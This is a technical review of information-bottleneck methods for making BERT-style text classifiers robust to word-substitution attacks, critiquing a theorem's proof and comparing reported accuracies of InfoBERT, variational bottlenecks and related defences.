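A search of arXiv found no published criticism of Theorem 3.2. Korshunova and colleagues dispute the robustness measured in earlier bottleneck models, not this proof. The objections below are therefore not established in the literature, but each includes an example that readers can check.

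The first error concerns a sign. A probability is at most 1, so B is at least 4.71 and ln(1/B) is negative. This makes B₁ and B₃ negative too. The proof multiplies a valid inequality by this negative factor without reversing it, so the result doesn't follow.

The theorem as printed can be false. Suppose that each text is a single word, either "film" or "movie", with equal frequency and different embeddings, and that the attacker swaps the two words. The swap loses no information, so I(Y;T) = I(Y;T′) and the left side is 0. On the right, p_min is 0.5, B is 9.42 and each embedding carries 1 bit, so the B₁ term is −29.9 and the B₂ term is 15.8. The attacked text contributes the same amounts, so the total is about −28. B₀ adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the theorem would imply that 0 is less than −27. Dropping the negative terms before the faulty step repairs the sign error, because removing them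 can only raise an upper bound.

The counting argument also fails when an attack lowers entropy, because the inequality in the proof limits only how far entropy can rise. Suppose the attacker replaces both "film" and "movie" with "picture". Each original has one adversarial version, so C = 1 and ln C = 0. But H(T) is ln 2 before the attack and H(T′) is 0 after it, a gap of 0.69 nats. To limit how far entropy can fall, C must also count how many ordinary texts share one adversarial version. Using the larger of the two counts corrects the argument, but the constant remains large whenever words have many substitutes.

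The variance step is also flawed. The proof splits V, the variation across all texts, into variation among ordinary texts plus variation among attacked ones, but omits variation between the two groups. If all ordinary texts had one representation and all attacked texts had another, neither group would vary internally, yet V would be positive. Compressing each group separately therefore does not stop an attack from moving texts from one representation to the other.

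A much shorter argument avoids all of these problems. T depends on the label only through the text, so I(Y;T) lies between 0 and I(X;T). Likewise, I(Y;T′) lies between 0 and I(X′;T′). Therefore

|I(Y;T) − I(Y;T′)| ≤ max{ I(X;T), I(X′;T′) }.

This bound has no constant and does not involve the rarest text. It is always smaller than the right side of Theorem 3.2 with the negative terms removed, so the theorem is true in that form even though parts of its proof are wrong.

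The shorter bound holds because a representation cannot lose more label information than it had. With three balanced labels, the bound is informative only if both I(X;T) and I(X′;T′) are below 1.58 bits, but a representation needs the full 1.58 bits to identify every label. A constant representation satisfies the bound with no drop under attack, but it cannot classify. In a deterministic network with a distinct embedding for every token, I(X;T) is fixed at H(X), so training cannot tighten the bound.

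### Mutual information is not accuracy

Even a tight bound on the drop in I(Y;T) would not limit the drop in accuracy, because whole representations can be reversed, like the cue described earlier. If a perfect classifier has one representation for positive reviews and another for negative ones, an attack that swaps the two leaves I(Y;T′) at 1 bit but cuts accuracy from 100% to 0%.

Someone who knew about the attack could recover every label by reversing the classifier's answers. I(Y;T′) measures what the best possible classifier could learn from the attacked representations, while the deployed classifier q learned its rule from ordinary text. Its average loss under attack splits into two parts:

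loss under attack = H(Y|T′) + average of D_KL[ p′(y|t′) ‖ q(y|t′) ].

Here p′(y|t′) is the probability of each label given t′ after the attack. If q gives 99% probability to its chosen label, the attack in the example raises its loss from 0.01 to 4.6 nats. H(Y|T′) is zero, so the entire loss comes from the divergence, which Theorem 3.2 does not bound. Wang and colleagues equate mutual information with performance because the classification loss gives a lower bound on I(Y;T). With only a lower bound, the loss can be very high even when I(Y;T′) is high.

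Information can also fall without accuracy falling, as in the earlier two-cue example, where a single cue replaced the vote count.

The same substitution appears elsewhere. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) uses I(Y;T) to measure robustness at a layer and applies the rule that later layers cannot add label information. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under an adversarial distribution, an image classifier's class scores contain all the label information in the image if the network's ignored outputs carry no label information and do not reveal the label in combination with the scores. But swapping the scores of two classes would preserve that information, so the result does not guarantee that the highest score belongs to the correct class.

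### Measuring dependence with kernels

A penalty can avoid mutual information altogether. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC. (This is a different team from InfoBERT's.) A function called a kernel gives every pair of inputs a similarity score, and a second kernel does the same for their representations. HSIC measures whether the two sets of scores vary together. For a batch of N examples, the estimate is

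HSIC = trace( K_X H K_Z H ) / (N − 1)²,

where K_X and K_Z contain the similarity scores and H is a matrix that subtracts their averages. No probability densities are needed. With the Gaussian kernels in their experiments, HSIC also depends on distances between representations, so it does not get stuck at a constant in a deterministic network.

The method adds two terms per layer to the classification loss:

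loss + λₓ Σ HSIC(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Y, Z_j),

where Z_j is the output of layer j. For a classifier with a single output h(x), Wang, Jian and colleagues prove that HSIC(X,Z) at any layer limits the variance of h across inputs. Their stronger theorem concerns an attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to r:

average |h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ c r d · HSIC(X,Z) / σ + smaller terms.

Here d is the number of input coordinates and σ² is their variance. The factor c collects limits on the functions involved and grows slowly as r shrinks. Unlike Theorem 3.2, this inequality concerns the classifier's actual output.

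The proof starts from a result of Greenfeld and Shalit that HSIC limits the covariance between bounded functions of X and of Z. The proof takes the first function to be an input coordinate, cut off at large values, and the second to be h. If the inputs are normally distributed, then by Stein's identity the covariance of coordinate xᵢ with h equals σ² times the average slope of h in that coordinate. For small attacks, the slopes determine how much the output can change.

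One step in this proof also appears to be wrong. It treats a limit on the average slope of h as a limit on the average absolute slope, but positive and negative slopes can cancel in the average. For a standard normal input and h(x) = cos 5x, the average slope is 0, while the average absolute slope is about 3.2. The theorem may still be provable another way, since HSIC limits the covariance of h with many functions besides the input coordinates.

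The bound's assumptions also fit text poorly. Word embeddings take a limited set of values and are not independent normal variables, and replacing a word changes its embedding by more than an infinitesimal amount. The bound also grows in proportion to d, which is very large for the embeddings of a whole text.

Wang, Jian and colleagues tested the penalty on images. The table shows results without adversarial training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). HSIC(X,Z) is the value at the last hidden layer, and the attack is PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

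| Training objective | MNIST HSIC(X,Z) | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | CIFAR-10 HSIC(X,Z) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 45.29 | 99.23% | 0.00% | 3.45 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Loss and input penalty | 0.00 | 11.38% | 10.00% | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Loss and label reward | 56.38 | 99.33% | 0.00% | 43.71 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| All three terms | 15.68 | 98.90% | 8.33% | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

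With only the input penalty, the network's output became nearly constant. The network was stable under attack but no more accurate than guessing among ten classes, an outcome the shorter information bound also allows. On photographs, the full method raised accuracy under attack from 8.57% to 34.85%, while HSIC(X,Z) rose from 3.45 to 6.07. The theorem would give a looser limit for the more robust network. Wang, Jian and colleagues take this as evidence that the label term is essential. On digits, HSIC(X,Z) fell as expected, but accuracy under attack remained below that of the nearly constant network.

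They call the gains without adversarial training modest. Adding the penalty to three forms of adversarial training improved accuracy on photographs by 0.05 to 1.5 points under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The largest gain on digits was 5 points.

### Penalising sensitivity directly

Pensia, Jog and Loh address a more basic weakness of mutual information, which is that its value does not depend on the scale of the input. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, add a penalty on Fisher information:

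Φ(T|X) = E ‖∇ₓ log p(t|x)‖².

Φ(T|X) is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a representation T changes with the input X. The objective rewards I(Y;T) and penalises Φ(T|X) and, optionally, I(X;T).

Suppose T is a single input X plus normal noise of variance 1, so Φ is 1. If we divide the input by ten and have the encoder multiply it by ten before adding the noise, T is the same, so I(X;T) and I(Y;T) do not change, but Φ rises to 100. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 now shifts the mean of T by 1 instead of 0.1. The bottleneck objective has the same value for both encoders, although the second is ten times more sensitive to an attack of the same size.

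Pensia and colleagues also turn Fisher information into a guarantee about predictions. Their classifier draws random samples of T for an input and takes a majority vote. Its margin is the probability of the winning label minus that of the runner-up. Moving the input by a small distance ε changes the distribution of T by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most about ε²Φ(T|X=x)/2. (The paper prints an equality, which in general holds only as an upper limit, because some directions may not affect T.) Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on how far the margin can shrink. The probability that a prediction survives every change of size ε is therefore at least

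P(margin > √η) − ( ε²Φ(T|X) + smaller terms ) / η

for any positive η. If Φ is 1, and 90% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, setting η = 0.25 guarantees that at least 86% of predictions survive changes of size 0.1, ignoring the smaller terms. For changes of size 0.3 the figure is 54%, and at 0.5 the guarantee is empty. Since it covers predictions rather than label information, accuracy under attack can be at most 14 points below clean accuracy in the case of ε = 0.1. The class swap cannot satisfy this guarantee.

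Pensia and colleagues prove that, for a given input distribution, a limit on the Fisher information Φ(T|X) implies a limit on the mutual information I(X;T), so robustness in this sense entails compression. The reverse does not hold, because a feature can carry little information about the input and still be easy to flip. For example, a random one-bit feature that switches from "negative" to "positive" around a threshold never carries more than 1 bit about the input, but making the switch steeper raises its Fisher information without limit and makes inputs near the threshold easier to flip.

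A gradient cannot be taken with respect to a word, so for text the embeddings would have to serve as the input and T would have to be a later, noisy representation. InfoBERT has no such noise at test time. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the embeddings, and the nearest acceptable synonym may be far away. Within those limits, Φ matches the embedding-space attacker that Wang and colleagues define better than I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) does, because only Φ depends on distances.

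### Worst-case information and later bounds

*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) keeps mutual information but accounts for the attacker by measuring how much information a representation retains after the most damaging allowed change. It connects this measure to robustness on a later classification task, but by the paper's own account, its results are "not enough to produce strongly robust models". Wang and colleagues describe the approach as essentially adversarial training against the worst change, and as developed mainly for images.

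Later work has improved the approximations without linking compression to accuracy under word substitution. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, derive a closer approximation to the bottleneck objective and report greater robustness. The approximation concerns only the objective, so the robustness result is empirical. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives a theorem about the generalisation gap, the difference between loss on training examples and expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. An attack changes the distribution, so a small generalisation gap doesn't rule out a large drop in accuracy.

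*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves an upper limit on the combined capability and robustness of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It names the trade-off found by Tsipras and colleagues as its closest predecessor. The formula for the limit subtracts I(A;δ), the information that the model's actions A carry about the attacker's perturbation δ. This term measures a response to the attack itself, which I(X;T) does not isolate. However, the theorem does not show that compression would reach the limit.

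## Penalising information in the sentence representation

Zhang and colleagues move the bottleneck from BERT's first layer to after its last. An extra layer between BERT's output and the classifier turns the 768-number output into a random vector T of 100 or 200 numbers, and the classifier receives only T. The penalty therefore applies to one vector that already reflects context. The noise in T is also present during training, whereas in InfoBERT it appeared only in the derivation of the loss.

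### The variational information bottleneck

The method comes from image classification. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, wanted to train a deep network on the bottleneck objective by ordinary gradient descent. The obstacle is p(t), the distribution of T over all inputs, which appears in

I(X;T) = E[ log p(t|x) − log p(t) ]

and which nobody can write down for a real network. They replace it with a distribution r(t) chosen for convenience. The result is

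E over x of D_KL[ p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ] = I(X;T) + D_KL[ p(t) ‖ r(t) ].

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;T) for any r. The gap is the divergence between the true p(t) and r.

The encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of T, then draws T from that Gaussian. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, so Alemi and colleagues use a standard device called reparameterisation. They draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set

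t = μ + σε.

If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and the draw is ε = −0.4, then t is 0.8. The randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. Raising μ raises t by the same amount, and raising σ changes t by ε times the increase, so t has a well-defined gradient with respect to both.

For each training example, the loss is

−log q(y|t) + β · D_KL[ p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ].

The first term is the usual classification loss, which handles I(Y;T) just as it does in InfoBERT. For the second, Alemi and colleagues take r to be a standard normal distribution, and the divergence for one coordinate is then

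½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

For a coordinate with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the text has no influence on that coordinate. Cutting σ to 0.05 raises the penalty to 3.0 nats, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Moving the means closer to zero lowers the penalty, but the noise then hides the differences between them. Later layers can't undo this effect while the noise is present, whereas they could undo the shrinkage of InfoBERT's embeddings.

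The variational bound is reasonably tight in simple cases. Suppose half the texts have a mean of 1, the other half have a mean of −1, and σ is 0.5. T then carries about 0.91 bits about which half a text belongs to. The variational bound gives 1.18 bits (0.82 nats), while CLUB, the bound behind InfoBERT's penalty, gives 5.8 bits.

One experiment by Alemi and colleagues closely resembles the later use with BERT. They used a pretrained image network to extract 1,536 numbers from each ImageNet photograph, then trained a bottleneck classifier on these. With β = 0.01, the classifier was 80.12% accurate and kept about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.87% and over 10,000 bits with β = 0. It could therefore discard nearly all the information without losing accuracy.

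The evidence on attacks was weaker. Alemi and colleagues tried to make 30 correctly classified photographs come out as "soccer ball". This always worked against networks without a bottleneck, and it worked for 17 of the 30 against the network with one. The attack also changed the labels of the other 13, though not to "soccer ball", so accuracy under attack was zero. The changes to the images did have to be larger, with an average length of 43.3 compared with 6.5 for the same classifier without a bottleneck. On handwritten digits, an attack that reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy left the bottleneck models with some accuracy, even when β was close to zero. Compression can't explain that result, because there is almost none when β is so small. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the form of the classifier, which behaves roughly like a quadratic function.

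### Before or after context

Zhang and colleagues object that InfoBERT assumes the embedding layer holds enough information for a prediction, although the meaning of words depends on how they combine. The objection fails if taken literally, because the full list of embeddings identifies the text and so contains everything the later layers could use. A better version of the objection concerns what each penalty can discard.

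Replacing "cold" with "chilly" has no bearing on the reviewer's opinion in "the film opens on a cold morning", but it might in "a cold, joyless film". A word embedding is the same in every text, so if the difference matters in any text, a penalty on the embeddings must keep the two words distinct in all of them. A bottleneck after the last layer can merge the two versions of the first example and still distinguish those of the second. The optimal encoder merges texts with the same label probabilities, so it must be able to treat the same substitution differently depending on context.

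Word-level penalties did slightly better in InfoBERT's own comparison, but it included no word-substitution attack. Zhang and colleagues attached their bottleneck to different layers of BERT, with a width of 100 and β = 1.0, and found that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both improved as the bottleneck moved to higher layers. They take this as support for compressing late, but the loss they added at each layer includes a classification term, so a bottleneck on an early layer also forces that layer to predict the label before it has combined many words. This would hurt the lower layers even if compression worked equally well at every layer. The argument for compressing after the model has combined context is sound, but neither experiment isolates the effect of where the compression is applied.

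### Results under four attacks

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full-length film reviews) and AG News. They trained for 10 epochs, or 20 on IMDB, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset except IMDB, where they attacked only 200 because of the number of queries. Each attack could change at most 15% of the words.

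Besides TextFooler, they ran three attacks. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for masked words, DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, and TextBugger combines typing errors with word swaps. They compared their method with their own implementations of InfoBERT and four kinds of adversarial training: PGD, FreeLB, SMART and TA-VAT. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "Bottleneck" is their method.

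| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 93.2 | 25.3 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 39.2 |
| SST-2 | PGD | 93.5 | 27.9 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 40.3 |
| SST-2 | SMART | 94.1 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 20.8 | 45.0 |
| SST-2 | FreeLB | 93.9 | 29.5 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 42.5 |
| SST-2 | InfoBERT | 93.9 | 31.5 | 40.9 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
| SST-2 | TA-VAT | 93.6 | 34.6 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 45.8 |
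| SST-2 | Bottleneck | 93.3 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 32.9 | 48.4 |
| SST-2 | Bottleneck and FreeLB | 94.1 | 40.4 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 51.6 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 94.5 | 9.1 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| AG News | PGD | 94.9 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| AG News | SMART | 94.4 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 37.8 | 61.2 |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.7 | 13.6 | 47.5 | 15.9 | 22.3 |
| AG News | InfoBERT | 93.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
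| AG News | TA-VAT | 94.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| AG News | Bottleneck | 94.2 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| AG News | Bottleneck and FreeLB | 94.4 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 91.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 24.3 |
| IMDB | PGD | 92.6 | 35.7 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| IMDB | SMART | 93.1 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 58.8 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 92.5 | 38.3 | 49.7 | 26.7 | 57.5 |
| IMDB | InfoBERT | 91.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 44.7 |
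| IMDB | TA-VAT | 92.5 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 51.1 |
| IMDB | Bottleneck | 91.5 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| IMDB | Bottleneck and FreeLB | 92.4 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 |

Under TextFooler, the bottleneck raised accuracy by 12.3 points on SST-2, 59.5 on AG News and 51.4 on IMDB. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

The lead over InfoBERT under the same attack was 6.1, 3.6 and 20.0 points. PGD alone reached 59.0% on AG News, so most of the improvement there doesn't depend on where the penalty is applied, or even on having one. On its own, the bottleneck beat every other defence in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were under BERT-Attack, where TA-VAT did better on AG News and IMDB, and PGD also did better on AG News.

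Adding FreeLB improved all twelve scores under attack. The combined method was the most accurate under every attack, though not on clean text. Under TextFooler, adding FreeLB gained another 2.8, 2.2 and 12.1 points. On AG News, FreeLB without the bottleneck reached only 13.6%, compared with 70.8% for the combined method, so most of the combined method's accuracy depended on the bottleneck.

The smaller differences are uncertain, particularly on IMDB. With 200 reviews and accuracy near 50%, the standard error from the choice of reviews is about 3.5 points. The 4.0-point lead over SMART under TextFooler corresponds to eight reviews. Zhang and colleagues report no spread across the three seeds, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove this error if they used the same 200 reviews for every seed. The 20-point lead over InfoBERT is too large for this error to explain.

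When the SST-2 tests were repeated without the 15% limit on changed words, TextFooler reduced the bottleneck model to 21.1% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for ordinary BERT, 9.5% for InfoBERT and 14.5% for TA-VAT. Adding FreeLB raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 23.3%. The bottleneck model kept its lead, but it lost nearly half the accuracy it had retained under the limited attack.

### How many queries the attacks needed

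| Training | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 | 314 | 611 |
| InfoBERT | 74 | 173 | 1,112 |
| SMART | 86 | 156 | 2,035 |
| Bottleneck | 105 | 516 | 2,078 |
| Bottleneck and FreeLB | 107 | 521 | 2,294 |

These are TextFooler's average queries per text. Part of the increase follows from the accuracy figures, because a successful attack stops early and a failed one keeps trying words. But on AG News the attack needed three times as many queries against the bottleneck as against InfoBERT, although their accuracies differ by less than four points. One possible reason is that many words had no replacement that lowered the bottleneck model's confidence. Trying such a word uses queries but none of the 15% allowance, whereas a swap that lowers confidence uses up part of it.

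The query counts also raise a doubt about the comparisons with two rival defences, PGD and TA-VAT. On AG News, PGD needed between 255 and 287 queries under all four attacks, and TA-VAT needed between 260 and 290. For every other method, the largest count was at least twice the smallest, as one would expect from attacks that search so differently. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on this. If the PGD and TA-VAT models were tested with a different attack setup from the others, the comparisons with them are less reliable, including the three in which the bottleneck did worse.

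### Layer width and β

A layer of 100 numbers restricts the classifier even without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested ten widths between 50 and 600 on SST-2. Narrowing the layer improved accuracy under attack with little loss of clean accuracy, until the layer became so narrow that accuracy under attack fell sharply. They then fixed the width at 100 and varied β from 0 to 6. Accuracy under attack rose at first and later declined. They attribute the decline to the loss of robust features along with the non-robust ones.

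Zhang and colleagues say that setting β to 0 turns the bottleneck into an ordinary linear layer, which makes it the right control for separating the effect of the penalty from that of a narrow layer. The initial rise suggests that the penalty contributes, but they show these results only as curves for one dataset and one attack. The main results table has no row for a narrow layer without a penalty, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 59.5-point gain on AG News came from the penalty.

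In the main experiments they used β = 0.1 throughout, with a width of 100 on SST-2 and AG News and 200 on IMDB. They chose these values on development data but don't say whether they judged them by clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. Tuning against an attack would favour the method in tests with that attack.

The curve for β also reveals a problem with the loss as printed. When β is 1 or more, no representation can have a lower loss than a constant one, because each nat of information about the label lowers the classification loss by at most 1 nat and raises the penalty by at least β nats. Yet in the plots by Zhang and colleagues, the two classes of SST-2 form clearly separate clusters at β = 1.0, and clean accuracy drops significantly only at β = 10. Either training stopped far from the minimum, or the code scales the penalty differently from the printed loss. If the code averaged the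 divergence over the 100 coordinates instead of summing it, β = 1.0 would act like 0.01, and the chosen value of 0.1 would act like 0.001. Both values would fall in the range where Alemi and colleagues obtained their best results on handwritten digits.

Zhang and colleagues replace the standard normal reference distribution with a Gaussian whose mean and variance they write as μ_X and σ_X², without explaining how these depend on X. The penalty is guaranteed to bound I(X;T) from above only if all texts share the same reference distribution. If each text had its own, the penalty could be zero with no compression. They also describe training as adjusting this distribution to lower the bound, but that alone only tightens the bound, and I(X;T) falls only when the encoder changes.

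### Which words the model relies on

To check that the bottleneck keeps robust features, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each word supports the correct label. They set the word's embedding to zero, recorded the fall in the probability of the correct label, and divided it by the total size of these changes over the sentence. SST-2 includes human sentiment labels for individual words, so they added up the scores of words that agree with the sentence's sentiment. On text altered by TextFooler, the sum was −7.9% for the baseline and 4.6% for the bottleneck model.

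Zhang and colleagues note that the sum tends to rise with accuracy, so it is not independent of the result it should explain. The baseline classified only 2.7% of these sentences correctly, compared with 37.1% for the bottleneck model. Two example sentences are more informative. In the first, the bottleneck model relied heavily on "joyless", while the baseline gave weight to "perhaps" and "the". In the second, the bottleneck model relied heavily on "slipshod".

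This is close to the opposite of InfoBERT's selection rule, which excludes the words with the largest gradients as fragile. Relying mainly on a decisive word such as "joyless" does not make a model robust, because an acceptable synonym may still change its answer. The word scores do not measure whether it does.

### Is the noise on at test time?

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their classifier samples T at test time or uses its mean, though readers could check the code published with the paper. This affects how to interpret the results, because random scores can disrupt an attack that chooses words by small changes in confidence.

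Turning the noise off also affects what the penalty guarantees. With the noise on, the penalty limits how many bits the classifier receives. Without it, T is the mean vector, a deterministic function of the text, so I(X;T) almost certainly returns to H(X), but the classifier has still learned to give the right answer despite random disturbance.

Adding random noise to the representation is a mild form of adversarial training. If σ is 0.5 in each of 100 coordinates, a typical noise vector has a length of 5. But along the one direction that separates two classes with means of 1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A word swap that moves the mean by slightly more than 1 in that direction changes the predicted class, even though this shift is much shorter than a typical noise vector, which the classifier tolerates.

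The evidence from images is mixed and does not settle the question for text. Alemi and colleagues averaged predictions over 12 samples of T, but setting σ to zero had no noticeable effect on their results. In the constructed problem with one reliable feature and a hundred weak ones, Korshunova and colleagues found an advantage only when they averaged over noisy samples.

### Separating robust from non-robust features

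A single bottleneck can only discard information. Several other methods instead divide the representation into parts. *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models* (2020) does this within the variational bottleneck by adding either a squared penalty or a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far several variables are from being independent. The division is meant to let a small change to the text alter some parts without changing others.

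Zhao and Mao (2022), in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, use attacked text to guide the split. Before training, they run TextFooler and DeepWordBug on the training set. From BERT's sentence vector they compute a part R and a part N. One classifier must predict the task label Y from R, and another must predict from N whether the text is natural or adversarial, a label they call Y′. The objective is to minimise

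I(R;N) − I(R;Y) − I(N;Y′).

The classification losses handle the last two terms. For the first term, another network learns to tell whether R and N come from the same text or different texts. The encoder learns to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, which would make R and N independent. At test time, the task prediction uses only R.

Their "non-robust" part, N, contains signs of tampering, such as unusual words and awkward phrasing, whether or not these predict the task label. This is not quite how Ilyas and colleagues used the term. Removing these signs from R could make the prediction less dependent on them, but R may still contain fragile features that predict the label.

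Zhao and Mao compared their method with several others, including VIBERT, a sentence-level variational bottleneck for BERT. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson had introduced VIBERT in 2021 to improve fine-tuning on small datasets, where a large model easily picks up irrelevant features. They did not design it to resist attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler on MR (another set of film-review sentences), SST-2 and SNLI.

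| Method | MR | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| VIBERT | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| InfoBERT | 6.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Training on attacked text | 7.1 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| DisenIB, split without attacked text | 8.5 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Zhao and Mao | 19.3 | 17.8 | 14.6 |

Splitting the representation and training on attacked text both seem to matter, since either alone achieved less than half as much on SST-2 as the two together. The method has an advantage in this table because it was trained on the output of the same attack used to test it. Zhao and Mao also tried four attacks not used in training. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The largest gain was from 8.6% to 27.5%, under a genetic attack on MR, but six of the gains were 2.2 points or less.

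A sentence-level bottleneck does not reliably produce gains of the size that Zhang and colleagues report. In the VIBERT row, accuracy on SST-2 is only 1.2 points higher than ordinary BERT's, whereas Zhang and colleagues gained 15.5 points on the same dataset when they removed the limit on changed words. The setups look otherwise comparable, since InfoBERT scored 9.9% in one and 9.5% in the other. Both methods place a variational bottleneck after BERT, so the difference must come from details such as the bottleneck's width, the strength of the penalty, the training schedule or the use of noise at test time.

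The most recent of these methods, presented in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), separates robust from non-robust features instead of relying on compression alone. Xu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single compressed representation loses robust features too, the concern that led Dong and colleagues to reward retention. Their method uses a separate line for each type of feature and a discriminator network to reduce the information the lines share. They report accuracy gains of 3.8% to 20.7% over six other defences in 96 experiments covering four datasets and four attacks.

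## Measured gains on adversarial text

Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on three kinds of adversarial text: inference questions written by crowdworkers, reading passages with a distracting sentence, and previously generated TextFooler output. Scores rose on all three. But most of this text was made to fool undefended models, so the higher scores may only mean that InfoBERT makes different mistakes from those models. When later teams attacked InfoBERT directly, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning but often no better than adversarial training alone.

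### Questions written to fool a model

For the first ANLI test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI and MNLI alone, with no ANLI examples. Half of the runs also used FreeLB's embedding perturbations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
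| RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 47.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 50.0 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| BERT | InfoBERT | 26.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| BERT | FreeLB | 22.2 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| BERT | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 25.9 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

With 3,200 test questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points for each overall score and about 1.2 points for the difference between two independent scores. InfoBERT's gains of 3.0 points for RoBERTa and 2.2 for BERT are therefore about 2.5 and 2 standard errors, respectively. The true standard error of each gain is probably a little smaller, because both versions of a model answered the same questions, but calculating it would require the individual answers. These estimates cover only the variation due to the choice of questions.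 Scores can also change when the same model is fine-tuned with a different random seed, and Wang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals.

Adding FreeLB to InfoBERT left RoBERTa's score unchanged and lowered BERT's by half a point. This result fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the two methods work better together.

The gains also depend on which model the crowdworkers were trying to fool, and each model improved most on questions written to fool a model of the same type. BERT gained 4.6 points on the first round, which targeted BERT-large, and at most 1.4 on the later rounds, which targeted RoBERTa models. RoBERTa gained 3.6 and 6.3 points on the later rounds but lost 1.9 on the first.

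The way ANLI's test examples were selected could produce this pattern without any improvement in understanding. Because the test sets keep only examples that the target model got wrong, an undefended model of the same type starts below the 33% expected from guessing. Any training change that makes its errors less like the target's should move its score back towards 33%. The score moved towards 33% in all six comparisons between ordinary training and InfoBERT, including the one where it fell. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed with InfoBERT, so the model was not simply guessing more. But we cannot tell from these results whether InfoBERT makes a model more robust or only changes which mistakes it makes.

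### Training on adversarial examples

In a second test, Wang and colleagues added ANLI's own training examples and another inference dataset to the training data. Every model then scored well above chance, so a gain can no longer be explained by a model moving closer to random guessing. They compared InfoBERT with FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, which applies adversarial training during both pretraining and fine-tuning. For SMART and ALUM, they copied the best scores from the original papers to save computation.

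RoBERTa scored 58.3% with InfoBERT and FreeLB combined, compared with 57.1% for SMART, 57.0% for ALUM and 56.2% for FreeLB alone. Wang and colleagues call the 58.3% result state of the art. Its lead over SMART is about 38 questions, or one standard error, so a new sample of questions could easily reverse the order. On BERT, the best scores were 51.2% for InfoBERT, 50.2% for FreeLB and 50.1% for ALUM, which are also too close to rank.

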